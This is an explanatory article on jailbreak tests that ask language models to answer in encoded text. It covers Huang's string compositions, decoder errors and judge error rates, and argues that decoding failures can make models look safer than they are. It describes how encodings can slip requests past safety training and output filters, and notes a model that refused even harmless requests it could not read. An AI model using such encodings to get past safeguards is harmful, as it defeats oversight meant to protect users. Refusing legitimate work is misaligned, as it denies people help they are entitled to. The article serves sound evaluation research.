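# Can a language model's encoded answers be decoded reliably, and what do decoding failures do to jailbreak measurements?

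## What does a jailbreak test with transformed text measure?

Some safety tests ask a language model to answer in altered text, such as a cipher or reversed word order. A program then decodes each answer, and a judge decides whether it is harmful. The percentage of answers judged harmful measures the model's safety only if the model altered its answers as specified and the program could undo the alteration. Either condition can fail while the percentage still looks normal.

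### Refusals, jailbreaks and judges

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It can use this skill to answer questions, translate or write code. Its developers want it to decline some requests, so they add safety training, which is further training on examples and human preferences. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a widely used set of harmful test requests, describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

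A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safety training should make it refuse. Testers use jailbreaks to find weak points before other people exploit them. Many jailbreaks change only how the text is written, by putting the request, the answer or both in a code. Safety training may cover fewer forms of text than the model can read and write, so the model may fail to refuse when the request or answer is encoded. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) credits this idea to Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). Encoding can also hide harmful content from a filter that scans the model's output.

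Test sets run to hundreds of requests, so testers rarely read every answer. They rely on a judge, which may be a keyword rule that looks for refusal phrases, a classifier, or a second language model with written instructions. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge reports a successful jailbreak. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) find the name misleading because the rate normally counts requests rather than individual attacks, so a request that succeeds in only one of many attempts may still count as a full success. They also distinguish the judge from the criterion for what should count as success, which an ideal expert would apply without error. Conclusions about safety concern that criterion, and the judge is often a poor substitute for it.

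Testers also disagree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sometimes failed to reproduce published success rates, partly, they say, because studies define success differently. Some studies count any answer without an explicit refusal, others require a substantive attempt, and others require an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose. HarmBench uses the second definition and counts a clear attempt even if the code in the answer would not run, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure a model's safeguards separately from its competence.

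### One test from request to label

In a harmless example, the tester picks the request "How do I keep bread warm?" from a fixed set and specifies a transformation, a rule that turns one text into another. Here the rule is the Caesar cipher, which moves each letter three places forward in the alphabet. The model reads the request, which may also be in code, and has to work out both what to answer and what form to answer in. If its answer is "Wrap it in a towel", it should write "Zuds lw lq d wrzho". A decoder, here a program that moves each letter three places back, recovers the English sentence. The judge receives the original request and the decoded answer and labels the pair.

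The model outputs only coded text, so everything the tester believes about the plain answer comes from the decoder. In an ordinary jailbreak test, a sceptic can compare what the judge read with what the model wrote, but here the model writes coded text and the judge reads the decoder's version of it.

Current benchmarks include an explicit decoding stage. In the pipeline of Maple and colleagues, published for the industry consortium MLCommons in October 2026, software first checks for a refusal, then checks whether the answer contains an encoding or an unusual format, and decodes or normalises it where necessary. It then scores the answer on whether it presents the harmful behaviour as acceptable and, separately, on whether it gives usable help. Under the scoring standard, evaluators should make "a reasonable effort" to decode the answer and score it on the meaning a user could extract. MLCommons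 keeps the decoding procedures confidential so that developers cannot tune their models to them. Authorised reviewers can therefore check this stage, but outside readers cannot.

### Huang's string compositions

The question of whether such answers can be decoded reliably goes back to Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*. Earlier testers had tried codes one at a time. Huang, working at the company Haize Labs, collected them into a single framework, added several new ones and set a condition for entry. A transformation f must be deterministic, and there must exist a function f⁻¹ such that

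f⁻¹(f(s)) = s

for any input text s. Equality mostly means an exact match, character by character, though Huang lets pass light differences, such as upper and lower case, that leave the content alone. The stated reason is practical. With an inverse to hand, a program can decode the text "without manual intervention or correction", and a test over a large number of codes can run by itself.

The same condition allows a program to chain codes. If g(s) = f₃(f₂(f₁(s))), then undoing the steps in reverse order restores the text: g⁻¹(t) = f₁⁻¹(f₂⁻¹(f₃⁻¹(t))). Huang calls such a chain a string composition. The paper's example begins with translation into German, although translating a text there and back seldom restores its exact wording. German is not in the paper's catalogue of 20 transformations, which fall into roughly six kinds.

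| Kind | Transformations in Huang's catalogue | "warm bread" under one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Changed order | reversal of the whole text; reversal of the letters in each word; reversal of the word order; prefix rotation (the first three letters of a word move to its end); spoonerism (two words swap their opening sounds) | daerb mraw (whole text) |
| Substituted letters | Caesar cipher; ROT13 (a shift of 13 places); Atbash (the alphabet runs backwards); leetspeak (digits replace similar-looking letters) | zdup euhdg (Caesar) |
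| Another notation | Base64; binary; Morse code | .-- .- .-. -- / -... .-. . .- -.. (Morse) |
| Added characters | tripled vowels; palindrome (each word followed by its own reverse); the sign @ between letters; stuttering | waaarm breeeaaad (vowels) |
| Changed case | alternating capitals | WaRm BrEaD |
| Format wrapper | Python code snippet; JSON; LaTeX document | {"text": "warm bread"} (JSON) |

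Huang wrote an encoding function and a decoding function for each entry, but notes in the catalogue that some transformations may not reverse exactly. Leetspeak and Morse code lose the distinction between capital and lowercase letters, which is harmless alone but interferes with alternating case in a chain. Huang also writes that the format wrappers are "not guaranteed to be invertible when performed by the language model", because a model asked for JSON may invent its own key names or nest one structure inside another. Huang sensibly made the decoders for these formats as flexible as possible, but this meant they were no longer the exact inverses that the definition called for.

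Huang tested the method on the 320 requests in the HarmBench test set, taking one deterministic output per prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the outputs using HarmBench's classification instructions. Mazeika and colleagues had checked their own judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, against human labels, but that check does not establish GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) replaced the model underlying a different judge and noted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the original's accuracy does not automatically carry over.

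The results are history by now. On five Claude and GPT-4o models of 2024 Huang reported success rates between 83.8% and 91.2%, where a request counted as soon as any one of 25 randomly chosen compositions worked. With a single composition per request the rates were low. What has lasted better is the measuring procedure, and there the printed formula deserves a close look. For a jailbreak method J and a set of N requests x, it amounts to

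ASR = (number of requests x for which JUDGE(x, LLM(J(x))) = unsafe) / N

where J(x) is the input after the method has processed the request and LLM(J(x)) is what the model writes back. No decoder appears. Taken literally, the judge would be reading Morse code. Huang's insistence on inverse functions makes it close to certain that a program decoded the answers first, but the formula gives that step no place, and so it gives the errors of that step no place. Writing D for the decoder:

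ASR = (number of requests x for which JUDGE(x, D(LLM(J(x)))) = unsafe) / N

Suppose the model has a plain answer a and applies f to it without error. Then LLM(J(x)) = f(a), the decoder D = f⁻¹ returns a, and the judge labels the right text. If the model writes anything other than f(a), D returns either a different string, which the judge labels instead, or nothing. A tester has to decide in advance how to count cases where D returns nothing, for example because the JSON is incomplete.

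### What "can the model invert it?" leaves open

People who ask whether a model can invert a transformation may be asking any of three questions, and Huang's condition settles only one.

They may be asking whether f can be undone at all. The answer depends only on the rule, so it is the same for every model. A transformation is invertible when no two different texts lead to the same output. The Caesar cipher is invertible, but a rule that deletes vowels is lossy, because "bread" and "broad" both become "brd" and no decoder can determine which one went in.

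Or they may want to know whether the model's output matches f. The intended transformation is the rule as a program would carry it out, and the performed transformation is what the model actually writes when told to apply it. Suppose the model in the bread example mistakenly shifts by 13 places instead of three and writes "Jenc vg va n gbjry". Anyone who guesses the shift can read the full answer, but the Caesar decoder returns "Gbkz sd sx k dygov", and a judge will find nothing harmful or helpful in that. Both ciphers are invertible, but Huang's requirement guarantees only that f⁻¹ undoes f, not that it recovers the answer when the model has applied f incorrectly. The note on format wrappers covers this problem for Python, JSON and LaTeX, but it can occur with every entry in the table, since a model can make mistakes in any of them.

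Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can undo f themselves, that is, read a coded text and say what it means. They used four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. All four could mostly read homoglyphs, a code that swaps letters for look-alike characters, with decoding scores between 0.88 and 0.98. A code that uses the bold letters of mathematical notation gave a perfect score on three models and zero on the fourth, Mistral-7B. None could read Base64, though any computer can decode it without loss. So a transformation can be fully invertible and still be unreadable to the model under test. If a test gives the request in plain English and uses a program to decode the answer, the model never has to read the code. In Huang's tests of single transformations, the same rule applied to the request and the answer, so the model had to both read and write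 the code.

### Where errors enter

The earliest failure is misreading the request. Nguyen and colleagues ran a test in which software translated requests into languages with little training text and translated the answers back. They read the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 merely repeated the request in English. The model had apparently treated the request as a translation task. A keyword judge finds no refusal in such an answer, so it counts the attack as a success. Over three models and 150 cases, this type of attack scored 96.0% with the keyword judge and 2.7% with a language model that looked for specific and convincing help. Zhang and colleagues recorded a misreading with the opposite effect. Mistral-7B could not read bold mathematical letters and refused every request written in them, harmful or harmless. A test with only harmful requests would have given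 it a perfect safety score. The direction of the error therefore depends on how a confused model behaves and on what the judge looks for, so a tester cannot assume that the measured success rate is too high or too low.

A model that has understood the request may still encode its answer wrongly, as in the muddled cipher above. HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success so that the score doesn't depend on the model's competence. This works for plain text, where a judge can recognise even a bad attempt. But if the model encodes its answer badly, the judge may see no attempt in the decoded text, and the score again depends on competence.

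Decoding can fail even when the substance of the model's answer is right, for instance when the decoder expects one JSON key and the model uses another. In the results, such a failure looks like safety. In the MLCommons benchmark, three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than they gave to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues say that the system may have failed to interpret the transformed prompt, the evaluation software may have failed to decode the answer, or the system may have detected the jailbreak, and that their results cannot distinguish among these explanations. The same uncertainty applies to attacks that use encodings and Unicode tricks, which drew unsafe answers at a mean rate between 12.0% and 14.9%, only slightly above the 11.08% for plain requests. They suggest that the models may have been unable to follow the codes, and they do not attribute the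 low rate to refusals.

Last comes the judge, which can err on a perfectly decoded answer. False alarms directly inflate the measured rate, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) puts it, while missed successes lower it. Chouldechova and colleagues write the relation down for the simplest case, with one answer per request and a judge that errs equally often on all of them. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes, then

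expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

On answers that people had labelled, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers (TPR 0.836) and flagged 37.9% of safe ones (FPR 0.379). With those values, the formula gives a rate of at least 37.9%, even for a model that never produces anything unsafe. But the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge must have flagged safe answers far less often across the full run than on the labelled sample, so putting the published error rates into the formula would not reliably correct the result. Maple and colleagues warn that the error may vary with the attack and the system under test, and they attribute part of it to answers in encoded or other unusual formats.

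## Which transformations can be undone, even when carried out perfectly?

Some transformations erase part of the text, so some answers could not be recovered even if the model made no mistakes. Testers can work out these losses by hand before they run any model.

### One-to-one rules and left inverses

An invertible transformation never gives two different texts the same output. Mathematicians call such a rule one-to-one. In symbols, for any two texts s and t:

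if s ≠ t, then f(s) ≠ f(t)

Huang's condition asks instead for what they call a left inverse, a function g with g(f(s)) = s for every text s.

These two requirements are equivalent. If f turned two different texts into the same string, g would have to return both texts for that string, but a function gives only one output for each input. Conversely, if f is one-to-one, g can be defined as a lookup table that pairs each possible output of f with the only text that produces it. A rule without a left inverse is therefore lossy, because it turns at least two different texts into the same string.

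The word "left" matters because g undoes f, but f does not always undo g. Some strings are not outputs of f. If f triples every vowel, "book" becomes "booooook", with six o's. The decoder g reads from left to right and, at each vowel, keeps one copy and skips the next two. It recovers every text exactly, even one that contains "sooo", whose three o's become nine. But no text becomes "booook", with four o's. Given that string, a decoder can report an error or guess "bok" or "book", but the rule supports neither guess.

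If a tester finds a string that the encoding could never produce, something went wrong before decoding began. The Caesar cipher has no such strings, because every string of letters is the shifted form of some other string. A Caesar decoder therefore always returns something, even if it is meaningless, and never reports an error.

### Equality up to case

To state Huang's allowance for case exactly, let n(s) be the text s with its case differences erased, which for ordinary English means turning every capital into a lowercase letter. The condition then becomes

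n(g(f(s))) = n(s)

and f may give two texts the same output provided that n does so too. "Bread" and "bread" may share an output, but "bread" and "broad" may not. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard that assigns a number to each character of the world's scripts, calls the erasing step case folding. It sorts all characters into separate classes, such as A with a, and replaces each character with one representative of its class.

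Without this allowance, alternating case is lossy, because "US" and "us" both become "Us". The Unicode standard states that "No casing operations are reversible" and gives the surname McGowan as an example. Once a program has put the name into capitals, no further change of case will restore the lowercase c between the two capitals. With the allowance, the decoder only has to turn everything into lowercase to undo alternating case.

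Whether it is safe to allow differences in capitalization depends on the text. "Polish" refers to Poland and "polish" to wax, and "send it to us" means something else if the last word is "US". Context usually settles the meaning in a full sentence, but it may not in a heading or a list. In technical text, a change in capitalization is more likely to change the meaning. Microsoft's guidance for software developers gives the example of s for second and S for siemens, a unit of electrical conductance. A milliwatt (mW) and a megawatt (MW) differ by a factor of a billion, and many programming languages treat "Total" and "total" as different names.

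In some languages, changing a word's case can also change its spelling. The German letter ß becomes SS in capitals, so "Maße" (dimensions) and "Masse" (mass) both turn into "MASSE".

Huang's allowance for lost capitals seems reasonable when a judge reads English prose and asks whether it gives usable help. In answers that consist of code, formulas or quantities, losing capitals can change the meaning, so a tester who relies on the allowance there should check whether it did.

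### Ciphers and changed order

The three letter ciphers in Huang's catalogue, Caesar, ROT13 and Atbash, lose no information. Each gives every letter its own substitute and leaves it in the same position, so two different texts never encode to the same result. ROT13 is its own inverse, because two shifts of 13 places go once round the 26-letter alphabet. Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, is also its own inverse. Accented letters and digits normally pass through unchanged, so the Caesar cipher turns "café" into "fdié", which decodes to the original.

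Reversing a whole text character by character can be undone just as reliably, since spaces and line breaks move along with everything else. Prefix rotation, which turns "bread" into "adbre", keeps the length of each word, and the decoder can move the last three characters back to the front. Words of three characters or fewer stay as they are, so the decoder can identify them by length and leave them unchanged.

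We can tell whether a transformation is invertible only if its rule is fully specified. The prefix rotation rule, "move the first three characters of each word to its end", leaves open whether punctuation counts as part of a word. If the encoder counts the full stop, "tea." becomes ".tea". If it sets the full stop aside, the word has three letters and stays "tea.". A decoder that counts the full stop would then move the last three characters to the front and return "ea.t". Each version of the rule is invertible, but each needs its own decoder.

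The same gap has larger effects when the rule reverses the order of the words. On single-spaced text the rule is its own inverse: "warm the bread" becomes "bread the warm", and a second reversal restores it. Now take a recipe in two steps, each on its own line:

1. Warm the oven.
2. Add the bread.

A program must find the words before it can reverse them, and it can find them in several ways. The table leaves out the step numbers and marks each line break with ⏎.

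| How the program splits the text | After one reversal | After a second reversal |
|---|---|---|
| At any run of spaces or line breaks | bread. the Add oven. the Warm | Warm the oven. Add the bread. |
| At each single space | bread. the oven.⏎Add the Warm | Warm the oven.⏎Add the bread. |
| Into lines, then into words | oven. the Warm⏎bread. the Add | Warm the oven.⏎Add the bread. |

The program that splits at any run of spaces or line breaks reverses the words properly but permanently loses the line break. Splitting at single spaces gives an exact round trip, meaning that applying the rule and then its inverse restores the original. But it treats "oven.⏎Add" as one word because no space separates the two halves, so they stay in their original order, which is hardly what a person would mean by reversing the words. Working line by line gives both a sensible reversal and an exact round trip.

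A programmer may choose between these methods without noticing. In Python, split() splits text at any run of whitespace, while split(" ") splits at each single space. Shinners (2004), in *string str.split() behaviour inconsistency*, reported the difference as a possible fault, using a text of three letters with one space after "a" and two after "b". The default, split(), returns only the letters. The other version also returns an empty piece for the extra space, which lets a program rebuild the original spacing. The default also removes spaces and line breaks from both ends of the text, according to the Python documentation that SkyLined (2008) quotes in another report. The tutorial site Real Python recommends the default for natural or messy text. This works well for counting words, but a word reversal that uses it loses the original spacing.

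Mixing the two splitting methods does more damage than using either one alone. If the encoder splits at single spaces and the decoder splits at any whitespace, the recipe comes back as "Warm the Add oven. the bread," even though both programs work as intended. A judge would then read a garbled answer, and the error would appear to be the model's.

A lost line break rarely changes the meaning of ordinary prose. But it can merge two cells of a table, join two lines of verse, or stop a program from running if the programming language uses line breaks and indentation to mark structure.

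### Added characters

Rules that only add characters are the easiest to undo, provided that the decoder removes characters by position, because all of the original text is still there.

Putting "@" between the characters of each word turns "bread" into "b@r@e@a@d". A decoder can undo this by keeping only the odd-numbered characters of each word. Deleting every "@" also recovers "bread", but it fails when the original text contains an "@". For example, the address "sam@example.org" becomes "s@a@m@@@e@x@a@m@p@l@e@.@o@r@g". Keeping the odd-numbered characters restores the address, while deleting every "@" gives "samexample.org". That error comes from the decoding method, since the transformation lost no information.

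Decoding tripled vowels can go wrong in a similar way. A program that shrinks every run of the same vowel to a single letter will decode "waaarm" correctly, but it turns "loose" into "lose" and "too" into "to". A spelling check would not catch these errors because the results are real English words.

The palindrome rule turns "warm" into "warmmraw", and the decoder keeps the front half. The back half repeats the same letters in reverse, so a program can also detect words whose halves don't mirror each other.

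Stuttering adds a copy of each word's first syllable and a hyphen before the word. Huang's example turns "hello there" into "he-hello the-there", although "there" has only one syllable, so the rule applied strictly gives "there-there". Both versions can be decoded, because the whole word follows the hyphen. However, the decoder has to cut at the first hyphen. "Well-known" becomes "well-well-known", and a program that keeps only what follows the last hyphen returns "known".

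### Leetspeak and Morse code

A common version of leetspeak writes a as 4, b as 8, e as 3, g as 6, i as 1, o as 0, s as 5 and t as 7. This rule is lossy because it leaves digits already in the text unchanged, so "Go" and "60" both become "60".

The instructions to the model demonstrate each rule on Huang's example sentence, which contains "60 (yes, sixty!) of them". A decoder that turns every such digit back into a letter would produce "go (yes, sixty!) of them". The words in brackets still show the number, but a recipe seldom repeats its numbers in words. "Bake for 15 minutes" would come back as "bake for is minutes".

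Whether this version of leetspeak can be fully undone depends on the text. If the text has no digits, a plain substitution table recovers everything except case. Versions in which 1 stands for both i and l lose information even on texts without digits, because "fail" and "fall" both become "f411". A person or a language model could usually guess the right word from the rest of the sentence, but in some sentences both words make sense.

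Morse code loses more than the capital letters that Huang notes. The official table, in the International Telecommunication Union's *International Morse code* (2004), gives each letter one signal, with no separate capital. The multiplication sign shares a signal with the letter X, the hyphen with the dash and the minus sign, and the colon with a division sign. The exclamation mark has no signal. Huang's example sentence has one after "sixty", so a program that encodes it must drop the mark, leave it as it stands or use an unofficial signal. If the program drops the mark, no decoder can recover it from the signals.

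A code's designers can prevent some collisions by requiring a separator, as Morse code does for percentages. The per cent sign has no signal of its own, so operators send it as 0/0. For 2%, the ITU tells them to send 2-0/0 rather than 20/0, presumably because the receiver might read the number as 20. The ITU's *International Morse code* (2009) has since replaced the older text, and still has separate provisions for multiplication signs, percentages and quotation marks.

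The gaps between signals also carry information. Operators leave a pause three dots long between letters and seven dots long between words. In writing, a space and a slash usually mark these gaps. Without them, "tea" (- . .-) becomes -..-, which is the letter X. The code has no signal for a new line, so a list in Morse is decoded as one continuous paragraph.

In prose these losses are mostly cosmetic. They matter where lost capitals do, especially in code, where losing an exclamation mark can reverse a condition.

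### Base64 and binary

Base64 is exactly invertible, though it looks far more scrambled than leetspeak. It was made to carry any computer data through systems that accept only plain characters. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the procedure. A computer stores text as bytes, which are groups of eight binary digits, or bits. Base64 takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and replaces each group with a character from a table of 64. The table contains the 26 capital letters, the 26 lowercase letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/".

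The word "Hi" has only two bytes, so the program must fill up the last group:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Bytes for H and i | 01001000 01101001 |
| Two zeros added, then cut into sixes | 010010 000110 100100 |
| The same groups as ordinary numbers | 18, 6, 36 |
| Characters from the table | S, G, k |
| "=" added to fill the fourth place | SGk= |

The decoder goes through the steps in reverse and discards the added zeros. Nothing is missing at the end.

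Base64 saves space by treating uppercase and lowercase letters as different symbols, so changing a letter's case can change the message. Capital K stands for 10 and lowercase k for 36. "SGk=" decodes to "Hi", but "SGK=" decodes to "Hb", with two leftover bits that should both be zero but are not. Josefsson permits but does not require a decoder to reject such a string. If a program puts the whole string into lowercase, "sgk=" decodes to the byte values 178, which is outside the basic set of English characters, and 9, which is a tab. Even a better decoder cannot always recover the capitals, because different Base64 strings can become identical in lowercase. For example, "bus" is encoded as "YnVz" and "buY" as "YnVZ", and both become "ynvz".

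Base32, a related code in the same standard, avoids this problem because its 32 characters include letters of only one case. "Hi" becomes "JBUQ====", and a decoder that ignores case can still read "jbuq====". The encoded text is longer, however. Base32 is not in Huang's catalogue.

The catalogue's binary encoding replaces each character with its eight-digit ASCII code. ASCII covers 128 characters, including the unaccented letters, the digits and the common punctuation marks, and the encoding loses nothing when a text uses only those characters. But ASCII has no code for é, curly quotation marks or the long dash that appears in Huang's example sentence as printed in the appendix. A programmer can switch to UTF-8, a wider standard that stores the long dash as three bytes, but the decoder must then use UTF-8 too, or it will return three wrong characters in place of the dash. Base64 also requires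 an agreed character encoding, because it encodes bytes without specifying which characters they represent.

### Spoonerisms and translation

Huang's example of a spoonerism turns "crushing blow" into "blushing crow", and swapping the opening sounds again restores the original phrase. This also works when a word begins with a vowel. For example, "warm oven" becomes "arm woven", and a second swap turns it back.

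Swapping the first sounds of paired words can't always be undone exactly, because English can spell the same sound in different ways. The words in "phone call" begin with the sounds f and k, so swapping by ear gives "cone fall". Swapping back restores the sounds, but the writer can't tell that the f was originally ph and may write "fone call". A program can avoid this by swapping letters instead, which gives "cone phall" and can be undone exactly, but this differs somewhat from the instruction to swap sounds. Any decoder also needs a convention for numbers and for a last word without a partner. The misspellings matter little to a judge, who can usually recognise the intended word.

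Translation loses information even when it is done perfectly. German uses "groß" for both "big" and "large", so translating back to English means choosing between them. A tester can hope to preserve the meaning, but can't count on recovering the exact words.

Paraphrase does not belong with case on the list of allowed differences, because closeness in meaning does not sort texts into separate classes the way case folding does. Each of ten successive paraphrases can be close to the one before while the tenth is far from the original. Somebody also has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, whereas a program can instantly check whether they differ only in case.

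### Chains of transformations

A decoder that undoes the steps of a chain in the wrong order can leave one of them in place. Suppose a program triples the vowels of "tea" and then applies the Caesar cipher. The word becomes "teeeaaa" and then "whhhddd". Shifting the letters back gives "teeeaaa", and removing the extra vowels gives "tea". A decoder that tried to remove the extra vowels first would find none in "whhhddd", then shift the letters back and stop at "teeeaaa".

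If every step is one-to-one, the whole chain is too. If the first step is lossy, so is the chain, because later steps can't separate two texts that have become the same string. If a later step is lossy, the result depends on which strings can reach it. Lowercasing, for example, is lossy in general. After Base64 it merges "YnVz" with "YnVZ", but after Base32 it loses no information, because no two Base32 outputs differ only in case.

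A chain of transformations can be invertible even when applying the separate decoders in reverse order fails. In binary, the letter H is 01001000. Leetspeak replaces letters, so it leaves this string unchanged, and binary followed by leetspeak loses no information. But an ordinary leetspeak decoder will turn the digits into "oiooiooo", which the binary decoder cannot read.

The allowance for case causes trouble of its own in chains. Base64 is exactly invertible and Morse code is invertible up to case for letters and digits, so either would pass Huang's test alone. Put Base64 before Morse, and "SGk=" becomes

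... --. -.- -...-

A Morse decoder returns this as "SGK=" or "sgk=", depending on which case its programmer chose. Huang's standard permits this difference, but the Base64 decoder then turns "SGK=" into "Hb" and "sgk=" into bytes that are not English text. A permitted difference is harmless only if every later decoding step also ignores it.

Huang's remark that a loss of case interferes only with alternating case therefore holds only if no chain applies Base64 before Morse code or leetspeak. Huang did restrict which chains could be randomly chosen. Binary and Base64 had to come after any word-level steps, which is sensible because Base64 text has no spaces, so reversing its word order would change nothing. Format wrappers had to come last. The paper gives these restrictions as examples, so there may have been others that prevented Base64 from being applied before codes that don't preserve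 case.

Alternating case followed by Morse code raises a different problem. "Us" and "us" have the same Morse signals, and so does every other pair of texts that differ only in case. In symbols, if A is alternating case and M is Morse code,

M(A(s)) = M(s)

for every text s. The decoder recovers the answer up to case, but the output would be the same if the model had skipped the alternating capitals altogether. Nobody can check whether it carried out that step. A tester who reports that a model handled this two-step chain has evidence for only one step.

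### Losses by transformation

The table lists the information that transformations permanently erase even when carried out perfectly. It omits the format wrappers, where the difficulty is finding the answer inside the wrapper. Huang describes each rule in a sentence or two and does not print the decoding programs. Those programs may resolve some collisions, for instance by treating a number that stands alone as a number, but the result would still be a guess wherever two texts share one output.

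| Transformation | What is lost | Does the loss affect content? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of the whole text | Nothing | No |
| Reversal of the letters in each word | Nothing, if the program keeps the spacing | No |
| Reversal of the word order | Line breaks and extra spaces, if the program splits at any whitespace; otherwise nothing | Rarely in prose; often in tables, verse and code |
| Prefix rotation | Nothing, if encoder and decoder treat punctuation alike | No |
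| Caesar, ROT13, Atbash | Nothing | No |
| Base64 | Nothing | No, but a later loss of case can ruin the text |
| Binary | Nothing within ASCII; other characters have no code | Seldom in English; more often in other languages |
| Leetspeak | The difference between a replaced letter and a digit; the case of replaced letters | Yes, wherever numbers matter |
| Morse code | Case, line breaks and some symbols | Seldom in prose; often in code and units |
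| Tripled vowels | Nothing | No, unless the decoder shrinks whole runs of vowels |
| "@" between letters | Nothing | No, unless the decoder deletes every "@" |
| Palindrome | Nothing | No |
| Stuttering | Nothing | No, if the decoder cuts at the right hyphen |
| Alternating case | All the original capitals | Seldom in prose; often in code and units |
| Spoonerism | Some spellings, if the rule follows sound | Rarely |
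| Translation (not in the catalogue) | Exact wording, and sometimes shades of meaning | Depends on the text and the translator |

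## Why is it hard to extract an answer from JSON, Python or LaTeX?

Format wrappers leave the words of an answer readable, so a person can usually pick it out at once. A program needs exact rules for separating the answer from the wrapper, but models arrange the two in many different ways. JSON is a notation that stores values under names called keys, Python is a programming language, and LaTeX is a typesetting system in which authors write commands among their text. Huang gives a one-line instruction for each wrapper: change the string "to be contained in a basic JSON schema", write it inside a Python code snippet, or make it part of a LaTeX document. None of these instructions specifies the key, variable or command that should hold the answer.

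### Instructions that permit many outputs

The Caesar cipher is a function, because it has exactly one correct output for each text. "Put it in JSON" is only a relation, which means that it pairs each text with many acceptable outputs. If R(s, t) means that t is an acceptable JSON version of the text s, a decoder D has to satisfy

D(t) = s whenever R(s, t)

Huang's condition is much weaker, since it concerns only the single output that the tester's own program would write. No decoder can meet the stronger condition if one output is acceptable for two different texts. For example,

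`{"title": "Tea", "text": "Boil the water."}`

may hold the answer "Boil the water." under a title that the model added, or a two-line answer that begins with "Tea".

A tester can remove most of this freedom with a stricter instruction, such as "put the whole answer, unchanged, in one field called text". JSON still allows extra spaces between its symbols and several ways to write the same character, but any JSON library handles both. Under the looser wording, the decoder can misread an answer even when the model followed the instruction perfectly, so the failure doesn't come from a mistake, as it does when a model botches a cipher.

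### One sentence in seven JSON forms

Suppose the plain answer is

Steep "Earl Grey" tea for 4 minutes.

The table compares three decoders. The fixed-key decoder returns the string stored under the outermost key "text". The joining decoder joins all the values with spaces. The model-based extractor is a second language model instructed to copy out the answer. The extractor's column shows what a careful reader would recover, and a real model may do worse.

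| What the model writes | Fixed-key decoder | Joining decoder | Model-based extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"text": "Steep \"Earl Grey\" tea for 4 minutes."}` | The sentence | The sentence | The sentence |
| `{"answer": "Steep \"Earl Grey\" tea for 4 minutes."}` | Nothing | The sentence | The sentence |
| `{"recipe": {"title": "Tea", "text": "Steep \"Earl Grey\" tea for 4 minutes."}}` | Nothing | Tea Steep "Earl Grey" tea for 4 minutes. | The sentence, perhaps with the title |
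| `{"text": ["Steep", "\"Earl Grey\" tea", "for 4 minutes."]}` | A list instead of a string | The sentence | The sentence |
| `{"action": "steep", "tea": "Earl Grey", "minutes": 4}` | Nothing | steep Earl Grey 4 | The meaning, in new wording |
| `Use fresh water.` followed by a code block with the first form | An error, or the sentence without the remark | An error, or the sentence without the remark | The sentence, with or without the remark |
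| `{"text": "Steep "Earl Grey" tea for 4 minutes."}` | An error | An error | The sentence |

The form with separate facts shows why joining the values is not enough. The unit of time is in the key "minutes", so the joining decoder returns 4 without a unit. If it also collected the keys, it would return "action steep tea Earl Grey minutes 4", which a judge could understand. But when decoding the nested form, it would then add "recipe", "title" and "text", which aren't part of the answer.

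Parsing cannot determine whether a remark outside the code block, such as "Use fresh water", is a stray comment or a useful part of the answer. A program that keeps only the JSON treats the remark as a stray comment.

The last form is invalid JSON. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, requires a backslash before any quotation mark inside a string, because a quotation mark without one ends the string. A crude repair that keeps everything up to the next quotation mark would return only "Steep". The standard also forbids raw line breaks inside strings, so a model that copies a two-line recipe straight into a field produces invalid JSON too. Numbers may not have leading zeros, so the time 07:30 cannot be stored as the number 0730.

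Whether such an answer counts as a failure depends partly on the tester's parser. Bray allows a parser to accept forms that are not strictly JSON. TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a parallel specification from the standards body Ecma International, advises conforming processors to reject them. One reasonable parser may therefore extract a sentence from an answer for which another returns an error.

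An answer can also lose text without any error. Suppose the model uses one key twice:

`{"step": "Boil the water.", "step": "Add the tea."}`

Bray discourages repeated keys, but the grammar permits them. Many programs keep only the last pair, so the recipe shrinks to "Add the tea."

### Python and LaTeX

Python gives a model more places to put the answer. It can write the tea sentence as a string to print, as a comment after the # sign, or as variable names and values such as `steep_minutes = 4`. A decoder that collects only strings misses the comment and the variable name. If it collects comments too, it also picks up remarks about the code, such as "define the tea".

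The model can even turn the instruction into program logic:

`for minute in range(4): steep("Earl Grey")`

The only string in this code is "Earl Grey". A programmer can see that the steeping lasts four minutes, but those words don't appear in it. Running the code doesn't help, because it prints nothing, and it stops with an error unless the model has also defined `steep`.

When code does print the answer, running it can interfere with other transformations. Suppose a tester asks for reversed words inside Python, and the model writes

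`print(" ".join(reversed(["tea.", "the", "Add"])))`

The strings read "tea. the Add" from left to right, which is the reversed text the decoder expects. If the decoder runs the program, it gets "Add the tea." and then reverses it a second time. Running unknown code is also dangerous. Bray warns against reading even JSON with a function that executes it, because the text could contain program instructions. This warning applies even more to Python that a model wrote during a jailbreak test, so a tester needs an isolated machine to run it.

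LaTeX documents begin with a preamble, which loads packages and sets the layout. A decoder can discard everything before `\begin{document}`, although this also removes any title the model put there. The body text is harder to clean up. A per cent sign starts a comment in LaTeX, so the model must write `\%` to print one. If it omits the backslash in "Use 50% milk and stir", the typeset page shows only "Use 50", while the source file still contains the whole sentence. The judge can then read the instruction to stir only if the decoder works from the source.

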